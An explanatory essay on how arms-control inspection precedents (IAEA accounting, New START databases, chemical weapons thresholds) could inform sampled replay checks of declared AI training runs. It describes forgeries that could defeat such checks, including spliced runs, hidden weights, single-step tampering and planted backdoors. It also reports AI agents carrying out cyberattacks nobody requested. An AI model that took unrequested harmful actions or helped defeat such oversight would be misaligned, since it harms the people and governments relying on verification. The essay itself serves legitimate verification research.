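# Arms-control precedents for checking declared AI training runs by sampled inspection

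## Declarations, inspections and the treaties that combined them

Sampled inspection checks whether parties are keeping an agreement when nobody can look at everything. Each party formally declares what it holds or has done, and a verifier, either an international agency or the other side, checks a part of the declaration that the party could not predict. Nuclear inspectors have worked roughly this way since the 1960s, and the missile treaties of the late Cold War and the ban on chemical weapons adopted versions of the method. Some proposals for agreements on artificial intelligence would apply it to large training runs, the often months-long computations that produce AI models. Each party would declare its runs, and the verifier would rerun randomly chosen parts to see whether they give the declared result.

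Inspecting everything would cost too much and reveal too many secrets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that states have to catch violators quickly and reliably, but will refuse a system that gives away too many industrial or state secrets or costs too much to run. Negotiators of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) wrote this limit into the treaty. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) cites two of the treaty's guiding principles, that inspection should avoid hampering a country's economic or technological development and that inspectors should follow the flow of nuclear material at "certain strategic points" instead of everywhere.

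The declaration shifts most of the labour to the inspected party, which has to keep track of its own holdings anyway. The verifier only has to check a sample, and sees nothing outside it. Even a small sample is useful if the inspected party cannot predict what it will include. A party with a thousand containers must then either keep them all in order or accept a risk of detection that grows with the number it tampers with. One stated aim of the model agreement for nuclear inspections is "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection".

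### Correctness and completeness

Inspectors distinguish between the correctness of a declaration and its completeness. A declaration is incorrect if an entry is false, as when a plant's books show more plutonium than its vault contains. It is incomplete if the party has left something off the list, such as a second vault, even if every entry is true.

Random checks of declared items test whether a declaration is correct. Inspectors make them during routine inspections, which are visits to declared sites that need no suspicion of a violation. These checks do much less to show that the declaration is complete, because an item missing from the list can never be drawn. A verifier who examines all 500 entries on a list has learned nothing directly about a 501st that the party kept back. Finding it takes leads from outside the declaration, such as satellite pictures, informants or trade records,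 and a right to follow them to undeclared places. That right comes from a challenge inspection, which someone demands because they suspect a violation, possibly at an undeclared site. A sampling plan with a 95% chance of catching a false entry may not raise the chance of finding a secret site at all, yet people often treat a good figure for correctness as assurance about completeness.

Carlson and colleagues explain that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was responsible for making sure that states declared all their nuclear material, but in the 1970s and 1980s it worked mostly inside declared plants. Its planners assumed that a state building a bomb would move material between declared and secret facilities, and that inspectors would notice missing or unexplained material at the declared ones. They knew that a state might instead run a wholly separate programme, but they thought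 inspectors could not detect one with the methods of the time. They also assumed that no government would accept inspectors "roaming around in sovereign States" in search of hidden plants. They expected governments with intelligence services to share what they found.

Iraq's nuclear weapon programme became known in 1991, even though the country was a member of the NPT and under regular inspection. Baker finds that this older system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, although all the weapon programmes involved came to light or ended before they produced a weapon. The strongest systems that followed have no known major failures. That record is encouraging but limited, because it rests on a few known attempts at serious violations and would not include any that went undetected.

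Declarations help with completeness indirectly. If a state has declared the location of every missile of a certain type, a photograph of one somewhere else is evidence of a violation, which it would not be without the declaration. The same would hold for AI. Re-running part of a declared training run tests whether the developer described that run truthfully, but it cannot reveal a run in an undeclared data centre. If the verifier learns of such a data centre by other means, however, the owner would have to explain why its declaration omitted it.

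### Three families of treaties

The IAEA, founded in 1957, runs the oldest of the three systems. Its first inspection procedures, in 1959, covered a single research reactor in Japan, and for a decade it monitored only the materials and plants that states had placed under its supervision. The NPT, in force since 1970, extended this monitoring to all nuclear material in every member state without nuclear weapons. A committee of nearly 50 countries wrote the model for these comprehensive agreements over 82 meetings, and the agency published it in 1972 as INFCIRC/153. The agreements don't limit how much material a state may have. The state declares its material and facilities, and the agency's inspectors check the accounts. They aim to detect in good time the diversion of a significant quantity, roughly the amount that might be enough to make one explosive device. After the discovery of Iraq's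 secret nuclear weapons programme, the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997, INFCIRC/540, which requires states that adopt it to give more information and wider access. More than 180 states have comprehensive agreements in force, and about 140 also have the protocol. Inspections continue, but the NPT is under strain. Its 2026 review conference ended without an agreed document, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

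The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, verified the missile treaties by inspecting each other's sites, without an international agency. Under earlier agreements, each side had relied on satellites to watch the other. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of fielding a banned cruise missile. START I, signed in 1991 and in force from 1994 to 2009, capped each side's long-range weapons at 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads attributed to them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined it after the Soviet Union broke up. New START lowered the caps in 2011 to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. Its on-site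 inspections stopped in 2020, and it expired in February 2026 with no successor.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans a whole class of weapons. It opened for signature in 1993, entered into force in 1997 and has 193 members. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague watched members destroy their declared stockpiles until 2023, when the United States eliminated the last of its own. They still make routine inspections of civilian chemical plants, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses. Any member may also demand a challenge inspection on another member's territory, though none has ever done so.

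The essay *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification that writers on AI tend to mix up. The IAEA checks activity inside a state to determine whether its civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. In arms control verification, states check whether each other's behaviour fits the limits they agreed. This second kind has no standard form. It was extremely intrusive under the INF Treaty, whereas the network that monitors the nuclear test ban works entirely from a distance, using some 300 sensor stations to detect explosions and sample the air.

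Writers who want an "IAEA for AI" usually have the comprehensive agreements in mind, but those bind only states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT, including the United States and China, choose which plants to offer for inspection and, as Carlson and colleagues note, may withdraw a plant at any time. The two leading AI powers have therefore never been subject to the system that people most often propose to copy. The United States accepted reciprocal inspections with Moscow, but only of a few types of weapon. The CWC is the exception, because the same inspectorate visits military sites and private factories in the United States and China as elsewhere. An agreement between those two countries on training runs would need elements of both industrial inspections and reciprocal weapons inspections, because inspectors would be examining the commercial work of private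 companies and would have to satisfy a rival government.

### Training runs, checkpoints and hashes

The AI models at issue consist mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. A training run sets these weights. The chips take a batch of text or other data, measure the error in the model's predictions, adjust the weights slightly to reduce it, and move on to the next batch. A large run repeats this cycle many times on thousands of chips. Engineers measure a run's size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform.

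Developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training so that they can restart from the latest one after a hardware failure. Checkpoints also divide the run into stretches that a verifier can check separately. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training that followed using the same code, settings and data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. This repetition is called a replay, and the full record needed to perform it is called the training transcript.

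A hash is a short digital fingerprint computed from a file of any size using a public formula. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit of the file gives an entirely different one. With a sound formula, nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the file from its hash or to construct a second file with the same hash. In a hash commitment, a developer gives the verifier the hash of a checkpoint on the day it saves the checkpoint, but keeps the checkpoint itself private. If the verifier asks to see the checkpoint a year later, it can recompute the hash to check whether the developer has altered the file. Computer scientists call this later request a "challenge", but unlike a challenge under a treaty, it concerns something already declared and implies no suspicion.

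### The 2026 calls to pace frontier AI

Scholars were comparing AI with nuclear weapons well before there was any AI agreement to verify. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies began to ask for limits themselves. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower gains in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons: AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed to start with outside evaluators working inside each company, then to set common limits among companies in democratic countries, and to seek coordination with authoritarian governments "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying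 compliance". White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed the call, while policymakers' reactions were mixed.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that each company adopt limits that depend partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a given milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, since it takes no account of the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Whatever measure companies choose, each will report the figure for its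 own run, and competitors will want a way to check it. Embedded evaluators may be enough among companies under one government, but the United States and China would each have to trust evaluators working in the other's companies.

Diplomacy has not yet reached that point. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). These arrangements set no limits for an inspector to check. Some of the preparatory work is under way, however. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn broad safety goals into specific claims that a verifier can test, and cautions that the available methods vary in maturity.

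Opinions differ on how much the older treaties can contribute. Hatz collects objections from critics of the analogy, who point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, largely in private hands and hard to detect. Hatz replies that a precedent can be useful even where it does not fit, because researchers can learn from why a nuclear measure would fail for AI. Baker is more hopeful and argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would be no greater than those nuclear inspectors have managed before. However, he is arguing for checks that rely on mechanisms built into the chips, and his argument depends on research that was unfinished when he wrote. Panda and McKeon expect the harder obstacles to be political, as they were for nuclear weapons. The end of New START supports their view. Perry World House attributes the failure to extend it largely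 to Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal, and better inspection procedures would not have resolved either problem.

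## How a declared AI training run could be checked by re-running samples

Replaying parts of a training run began as a way to settle who owned a model. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed "proof-of-learning", in which a company that had trained a model could produce training records that a thief would not have. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted the idea to possible government rules on AI training, where the verifier wants to know whether a developer has described its run truthfully.

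### One check from start to finish

A developer who saves a checkpoint every 100 steps in a run of 100,000 steps, where each step adjusts the weights once, divides the run into 1,000 segments. A verifier who replays 20 of those segments repeats 2% of the computation.

During training, the developer keeps the transcript, including the random seed and the order in which the run used the data. Along with the model's weights, each checkpoint has to hold the running averages of earlier corrections kept by the program that adjusts the weights, the run's position in the data, the current learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment) and the state of the random number generator. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for auditing companies that adapt language models for customers, and notes that a run restarted without these details can take a different course, even if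 the saved weights look plausible.

The developer then commits to the record by giving the verifier hashes of it. One hash can cover many files. In *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking deep-learning runs, the scientist who trained the model hashes all the checkpoints from one pass through the data and combines the hashes in pairs until one is left. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the scientist prove later that a checkpoint was in the set without handing over the others.

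The verifier draws the sample after receiving the hashes, using random numbers generated only then, so the developer cannot know in advance which segments will be checked. *SciCheck* repeats the draw after every pass through the data, and the developer may then delete the checkpoints that were not drawn. This would save considerable storage for large models, since a single checkpoint can take up terabytes.

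For each segment in the sample, the developer supplies the starting checkpoint and the data batches that followed it. The verifier confirms that these match the hashes, runs the 100 steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Both sides have to accept the hardware, because the verifier must trust the output and the developer must be sure that its weights and data won't leak. Shavit suggests a small "trusted cluster" with no outside connection, which would report only whether the check succeeded.

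A replay does not always reproduce the declared weights exactly, so the original test allows a tolerance, ε. If *W* is the declared checkpoint at the end of the segment and *W′* is the result of the replay, the verifier accepts the segment when the distance ‖*W* − *W′*‖ is smaller than ε. *SciCheck* measures this distance relative to how far the weights moved during the segment, because late in a run they may move so little that a developer could skip the segment, resubmit its starting weights and still pass a test with a fixed tolerance.

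A verifier can also choose part of the sample from steps that look suspicious. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by how unusual their reported errors and weight changes were, then drew some of the sample from the top of the ranking and the rest from the whole run. In 200-step runs of a model with 7 billion weights, the top group contained 9 of the 15 steps at which they had altered the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 at which they had skipped the adjustment. They then timed audits on a smaller model, using samples large enough to have at least a 90% chance of including an altered step. Guided audits took 49% and 67% less time than random ones in two tests with altered learning rates, but 38% more in a test with skipped adjustments that the ranking had missed. The savings are optimistic because the researchers used the known positions of the altered steps to set the sample sizes. A real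 developer could also smooth its reports to keep altered steps out of the top group, so a verifier would always need to draw part of the sample at random.

### Three designs for the system around the replay

A replay can only test a transcript that the developer has handed over. The main designs differ in how they connect that transcript to what the chips did.

Under Shavit's proposal, firmware on each chip pauses the computation at random moments and stores a hash of the piece of the model in that chip's memory. The moments have to be random because a developer could otherwise swap in a harmless model just before each recording. Inspectors later draw a random sample of chips from a register of owners. They examine the chips at the data centre, or at a neutral site if the owner ships them there, checking serial numbers, looking for physical signs of tampering and reading out the hashes. For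 every hash, the developer must produce a training transcript that leads to those weights, and the verifier tests the transcript by replay. A single chip can expose a whole run, and Shavit derives a formula for how many chips inspectors must sample to find one that was used in the run. The developer needs transcripts for its small runs as well, because inspectors can't tell from one piece of a model how large the run was.

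This design can catch an undeclared run on a registered chip because the log exists whether or not the developer declares anything. But it depends on chips with the right security features, which many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold when Shavit wrote did not have. The firmware also cannot easily distinguish AI training from other work such as climate modelling, so an agreement would have to exempt some chips from the logging.

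Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, doubt that the chips' own security would hold against a government. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the relevant security technologies from Intel and its competitor AMD. Their report divides verification into declared and undeclared uses of large numbers of chips. For declared uses, the verifier has to establish that models and their outputs were produced as the developer claims and have the properties the rules require. For undeclared uses, it has to establish that known data centres ran no large undeclared jobs and that there are no hidden data centres.

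This resembles the older distinction between correctness and completeness. Replay only helps establish that a declared model was produced as claimed. For the remaining tasks, Baker and colleagues turn to methods such as taps on network cables, compute accounting (checking that the declared work explains the chips' measured activity), whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They want several layers, each strong enough to verify compliance alone, so that verification would still work if one failed.

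*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that rival governments will never agree on a complex chip that both can trust. Its design therefore leaves the AI chips unchanged and puts simple devices on the cables. Each device copies everything that enters or leaves a group of chips, hashes it in small pieces and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The developer stores the data itself and a list of which pieces belong to which job.

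The verifier can pick hashes at random at any later date while the developer still keeps the data. The developer then feeds the corresponding data into a sealed auditing environment inside its own data centre. This environment contains three small computer clusters, provided by the developer, the verifier and a third party. The clusters repeat the computation independently and release a verdict only if they agree. If the data is missing or does not match its hash, the developer fails the audit. If the data matches but the replay gives a different output, the two sides investigate, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. Each cluster can use fast commercial chips that its owner does not fully trust, because a small, simple controller gives them the inputs but withholds the claimed output, which a compromised chip could otherwise copy.

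Engineers could add this design to existing data centres, and its hashes cover all the traffic, including that of jobs missing from the developer's list. But it suits training less well. Cankaya works through the procedure for a single request to a finished model, which a self-contained group of a few hundred chips can serve, whereas a training run may occupy an entire cluster. Either the monitored group would then have to be as large as the cluster, or the devices would have to sit on the links between chips, where the traffic is so heavy that they could probably record only random samples.

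### Why a matching replay is not proof

A matching replay shows that the declared steps lead from one declared checkpoint to the next. Baker and colleagues, borrowing from Choi and colleagues, call this faithfulness. A verifier also needs uniqueness, which means that the only practical way to produce such a consistent record is to carry out the run it describes.

Some forgeries are simple. Under an agreement that caps the size of training runs, a developer could present one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights at which the previous one stopped. Every segment would replay correctly. The developer could also claim that a set of trained weights was a random, untrained starting point. Baker and colleagues describe a more elaborate forgery, in which a fake training program reads finished weights hidden in its data and writes them over the old ones. Replaying this program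 would give the declared result every time.

The verifier can rule out some forgeries by restricting what counts as a legitimate run, mainly by requiring a verifiably random start. The developer has to generate the initial weights from a short seed with a public formula, and the verifier repeats the calculation. A run that secretly continues an earlier one fails this check, because no short seed would produce weights that are already trained.

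Someone who wants to forge a path to a particular set of weights can also try to order the data so that each batch pushes the weights in the desired direction. A verifiably random data order prevents this. Shavit suggests that the developer should also commit to its data and settings at the start of the run, before it knows which weights the chips will happen to record. A forger would then have to construct a training history for weights that do not exist yet.

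Neither restriction stops a developer from joining the records of two different runs into one. The only false segment is the one at the join, and a random sample of 20 segments out of 1,000 has a 2% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running low-compute tests on every segment as well as replaying a few. These tests might check for sudden jumps in the weights, or for signs that each checkpoint has memorised the data it should have been trained on most recently.

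A small alteration within a genuine run poses a similar problem. If a developer tampers with the weights at one step, all the later steps still replay correctly, because they start from the tampered weights. The change may still matter a great deal. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Sampling is therefore much better suited to checking a rule about the total size of a run than a rule about what the model must never have learned, because a developer can only break a size rule substantially by misreporting a lot of computation.

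It is unclear how much security these restrictions provide together. Researchers have published forgeries that defeated the original proof-of-learning checks, and Baker and colleagues describe the current defences as heuristics with only limited experimental testing. Shavit adds that forgery is harder to prevent in arms control than in disputes over who owns a model. A thief is assumed to have only the finished model and the training data, without the order in which the run used the data, whereas a developer hiding a violation has the true transcript and may be willing to use more computing power on the forgery than on the run itself. The verifier does have one advantage, because the developer must commit to its transcript without knowing every test that will follow. The IAEA likewise keeps some of its detection methods secret.

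Reinforcement learning makes the rule about data order hard to apply. In this kind of training, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the weights change so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The developer cannot commit to the data in advance or shuffle it, because the model generates the data during training and the attempts at step 5,000 depend on the weights at step 4,999. Both Shavit and Baker and colleagues recognise this problem, but neither has a tested solution. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the developer did not generate the data in a way that would help a forger. A verifier might also replay the attempts, although it would have to rely on recordings for anything that came from a human rater or an outside website. The gap is awkward because limits based on pretraining loss would, as Kaplan warned, also miss the later stage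 of training, which includes reinforcement learning.

### How exactly a run can be repeated

Shavit expected two repetitions of the same run to diverge. The differences come from chips rounding numbers to a limited number of digits. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4, so the result is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and the order of addition depends on the software, the type of chip and the amount of work the chip is doing at once. Chip designs also differ in how they round, which *Hawkeye* (2026) treats as a separate, hardware-based cause of mismatches.

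These differences can be large. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements on a model with 7 billion weights, where changing the batch size, number of chips and chip generation shifted accuracy by up to nine percentage points. A tolerance wide enough to allow for such differences also leaves room for cheating, since a developer can blame any small mismatch on rounding.

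For inference, the use of a finished model to produce output, randomness is largely no longer an excuse for mismatched results. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran unmodified open-source software repeatedly and found that most of the apparent randomness came from differences in conditions. Results were identical to the last bit when the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, the division of work among chips and the number of requests in a batch were all the same. True randomness appeared only in some programs for compressed models. These programs used "atomic" additions, which add partial results to a sum in whatever order they arrive.

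Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. For one of the two main components of a small language model, it reproduced every intermediate value from four types of NVIDIA chip. For the other, more complex component, it matched all 71 million values in a test. A verifier who knows the conditions therefore doesn't need the developer's hardware, and can treat any mismatch as a failure that needs explaining. The rounding is also useful evidence, because a false statement about the software or hardware would usually cause a mismatch in the last digits.

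Cankaya tested only inference. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and the chips then combine their results. *DASH* (2026) traces one source of variation in the backward pass to a sum whose parts come from many units of the chip. Conventional software adds the parts in the order they arrive, which can differ between runs. Adding them in a fixed order removes this variation.

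Several teams have made training repeatable in this way. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. This was fine-tuning, a short further training of a finished model, and their method changed only a small number of added weights. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, trained a complete model with 1.6 billion weights. Anyone can replay any step of its pretraining on a single NVIDIA chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and get exactly the same result. To achieve this, they fixed the order of every sum and made the order of the data independent of the number of chips, which made training somewhat slower.

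Evidence from the largest models is less complete. Baker and colleagues report that Google trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior* describes the training software of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 as deterministic from end to end. An earlier attempt to make inference software add numbers in a fixed order reduced the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20%, whereas DeepSeek's developers report minimal overhead. But Donaghy and colleagues explain that a deterministic program, which gives the same result each time on the same kind of machine, may give a different result on another kind. To check such a run, a verifier would need matching chips or a way to imitate their rounding that also works for training.

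### What has been built and what exists only on paper

Researchers have built and tested the replay, the hash commitments and the random draw. In a random audit of a model with 7 billion weights, Xia and colleagues' prototype rejected a false report about the size of a weight change. It also caught false error figures and skipped adjustments when the auditors chose the steps deliberately. Gensyn has publicly released the software for auditing its model, together with all the data and checkpoints. In both cases the auditor has full access to the model, the checkpoints and the training data, so neither test shows that a verifier can replay a run whose owner wants to keep it secret.

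The equipment for that harder case exists mostly as designs. Shavit's logging firmware, register of chips and trusted cluster were proposals, and Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies they discuss have yet to be built or stress-tested. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify in some detail a device for hashing a data centre's traffic. They expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but they have not built one, and they leave the replay to others. The device also has to remove messages that a developer might hide in the timing or formatting of the traffic. The most advanced equipment they know of for doing this is a reprogrammed commercial network switch, and an agreement between rival governments would probably need purpose-built hardware.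 The auditing environment with three clusters is at an even earlier stage. Open questions include how to install the equipment securely and how to supply it with power.

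## Making declarations specific enough to check

A verifier can replay part of a training run only if the developer has declared which run it was, when it took place and which chips it used. A company that reports having "trained two large models this year, within the agreed limit" gives an inspector almost nothing to test, because the company can decide afterwards what it meant by "large" or "trained". Parties to the older treaties had to name particular objects, places, dates and quantities, and agreed beforehand how to count them. The method depended on what they were counting. A missile can carry a serial number, but a plant has to measure the plutonium in a tank of acid, and a chemical that thousands of factories use matters only above a certain amount.

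### Following a missile through the New START database

Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data twice a year on their facilities, the number and location of their long-range weapons, and their total number of warheads. Between these exchanges, they notified each other of events such as movements, flight tests and the appearance of new kinds of weapon. The U.S. State Department listed 43 types of notification. By April 2022 the two sides had exchanged 23,609 notifications, or nearly six a day since the treaty took effect in February 2011, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*.

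New START required a unique identifier on every missile and heavy bomber it covered, so each side could follow individual weapons through the database. The U.S. State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines an identifier as a non-repeating production number that the owner applies using its own technology. The idea came from START I, which required identifiers only on missiles for mobile launchers.

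The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, sets out how the treaty's database would track a new American submarine-launched missile. At least 48 hours before the missile left the factory, the United States had to notify Russia, which could then watch for it by satellite. The missile came under the treaty as it left, and the database listed it as non-deployed at a named place. Once it was loaded into a submarine's launch tube, it counted as deployed, which required another notification. If the navy took it out for maintenance, both the missile and the tube became non-deployed, and the United States had five days to report the change. The form for reporting such a change, which the U.S. Department of Defense has published, has fields for the weapon's type and identifier, the coordinates, the submarine's name, the date, the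 change in number and the new total.

An inspector at a base could therefore prove an entry false, for example by finding a missile whose number the database placed elsewhere, or one with no number. The owner could have copied a number onto a second missile, but would then have had to keep inspectors from ever seeing both.

The database was useful only while both sides kept it up to date. NTI's *New START Treaty* recounts that Russia stopped sending notifications and data updates after announcing in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty, and that the United States began withholding its own in June 2023. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) said that the United States could not certify Russia's compliance.

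### Agreeing what counts as one

An identifier shows which missile an entry refers to, but the parties also had to agree what a missile was. American missiles travel in separate stages, so under New START the first stage counted as the missile. A launch canister counted as containing a missile from when it left the plant where it was loaded until the missile was launched or removed for elimination, so neither side could avoid the count by declaring a closed canister empty. Other rules fixed when a new weapon began to count. A silo began to count when its door was first installed and closed.

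Warheads were harder to check. Under START I, every missile of a given type counted as carrying a set number of warheads, even if the owner had loaded fewer. This attribution rule was crude, but inspectors could check the total by counting missiles. Under New START, the parties counted how many re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads down through the atmosphere, were actually mounted on each missile. This figure was more accurate, but inspectors had to look at the front of individual missiles, where they could use radiation detectors to confirm that decoys and ballast were not nuclear.

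The parties kept an attribution rule for bombers that counted each one as one warhead. Neither side had nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so the parties preferred this artificial number to an actual count, which would have been zero regardless of what the bombers could carry.

### Balancing the books of a nuclear plant

Much of the world's nuclear material is powder, gas or liquid, which can't carry serial numbers, so inspectors rely on bookkeeping. Each plant consists of one or more material balance areas, within which the operator can measure all the material that enters, leaves or is on hand.

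The IAEA (2022) describes the reports in its safeguards glossary. Inventory change reports record each batch that enters or leaves an area, with a code for the reason, such as an import, a shipment or a discard. From time to time the operator measures everything in the area. The state then sends a physical inventory listing, which sets out every batch separately, and a material balance report, which compares the measured total with the total in the books. The difference is the material unaccounted for:

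MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

"Receipts" and "shipments" here cover all increases and decreases, including material that a reactor creates or uses up. At most reactors, where the fuel stays in sealed assemblies that inspectors can count, MUF should be exactly zero. In a plant that handles loose material, it is almost never zero because of small measurement errors.

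Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 600 kg and ships 580 kg. Its books show 120 kg, but the operator measures only 113 kg at the end of the year, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 7 kg. Whether this is alarming depends on the measurement error, expressed as a standard deviation (σ). The IAEA expects a σ of about 0.5% when a plant of this type closes its balance, which is 3 kg for 600 kg of receipts.

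Inspectors usually raise an alarm when MUF exceeds either 2σ or 3σ. In this example, 7 kg is above the 2σ limit of 6 kg but below the 3σ limit of 9 kg. Errors alone would put about one balance in 22 outside the 2σ limit and about one in 370 outside the 3σ limit, counting apparent gains as well as losses. But inspectors would miss more real losses with the 3σ limit. If someone had removed 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, the alarm would go off about 75% of the time with the 2σ limit and 37% with the 3σ limit.

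For planning, the IAEA (1985) used a detection probability of 90–95% and a false alarm probability below 5%. A loss must be about 3.3 times σ for inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting it with a 5% chance of a false alarm. At the imaginary plant, that is about 10 kg, slightly more than one significant quantity.

### When the error is larger than a bomb

Measurement error grows with the amount of material that passes through a plant, but the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) gives figures for a plant that extracts plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, the planned size of Japan's Rokkasho plant. If the fuel is 0.8% plutonium, it contains 6,400 kg of plutonium. A 1% error is 64 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect a loss from the annual balance only if it reached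 211 kg, or 26 significant quantities. If measurements were five times as precise, the threshold would still be about five significant quantities.

Such a discrepancy occurred at Tokai, a smaller Japanese plant. In 2003 the Japanese government announced that over some 25 years the plant had yielded about 206 kg less plutonium than expected, roughly 3% of the total. The government later attributed most of the gap to plutonium in waste and to radioactive decay. Nobody showed that any plutonium had been stolen, but the accounts alone could not have ruled out theft.

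The Office of Technology Assessment explains why these measurements are difficult. When spent fuel leaves the reactor, operators calculate how much plutonium it contains, but they cannot measure the amount accurately until they have dissolved the fuel in acid. The solution then moves through tanks and pipes behind thick shielding, and some plutonium stays in the equipment. Some instruments also read consistently too high or too low, and repeating a measurement does not remove that error.

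More frequent balances help detect sudden losses. In the example of the large plant, the error over one month is only 5.3 kg, so inspectors could reliably detect a sudden loss of about 18 kg. But someone who took a little each month could still stay below the detection limit. Operators can also estimate the material inside the process every day or week, but this would still leave uncertainties of 15 to 30 kg at large plants, according to one estimate cited by the Office of Technology Assessment. Cameras, seals and checks of the plant's design make theft harder, although it is difficult to say by how much.

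The IAEA's glossary distinguishes two ways of hiding a theft. A state may leave the stolen material in its accounts. Some container then holds less than recorded, and an inspector can find the shortfall by measuring that container. In "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), the state instead removes the material from both the plant and the accounts. Every remaining entry is true, so random checks find nothing, and the theft appears only as a somewhat larger MUF. The material balance therefore tests whether a declared plant's accounts are complete, which sampling cannot do. But a state can manipulate the balance too, by reporting a false discard or transfer to waste to bring MUF back to a normal value. The IAEA calls such entries "MUF tuners" if inspectors have not verified them.

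### Thresholds for ordinary chemical plants

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not want to declare every drum of ordinary industrial chemicals. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with very few peaceful uses. No member may hold more than one tonne of these in total, and only for permitted purposes such as medical research or testing gas masks. For the other chemicals, the duty to declare a site depends on the amounts it handles in a year:

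| Chemicals | Example | Declaration threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, the incapacitating agent BZ | BZ | 1 kg per plant |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | PFIB, a by-product of making Teflon | 100 kg per plant |
| Schedule 2, ingredients of weapons | thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | 1 tonne per plant |
| Schedule 3 | phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes per plant |
| Other organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | many pesticides | 30 tonnes per plant |
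| Other organic chemicals in general | many solvents | 200 tonnes per site |

The thresholds apply to individual plants or sites because that is where inspectors go. From a national figure of 5,000 tonnes of phosgene, inspectors could not tell which sites to visit, or whether the figure represented one large factory or a hundred small users. A plant manager can also apply a plant-level threshold using the company's records alone. The convention defines "plant site", "plant" and "unit" of equipment separately, since otherwise an owner could change what it had to declare by redrawing the boundaries between them.

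Such thresholds leave a gap, because two plants that each make 29 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical may both go undeclared. Members must also report national totals for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, which gives the inspectorate a rough idea of how much activity lies below the thresholds. Mixtures were another difficulty, because members did not agree until 2009, twelve years after the convention took effect, on how dilute the most toxic Schedule 2 chemicals had to be before a plant could ignore them.

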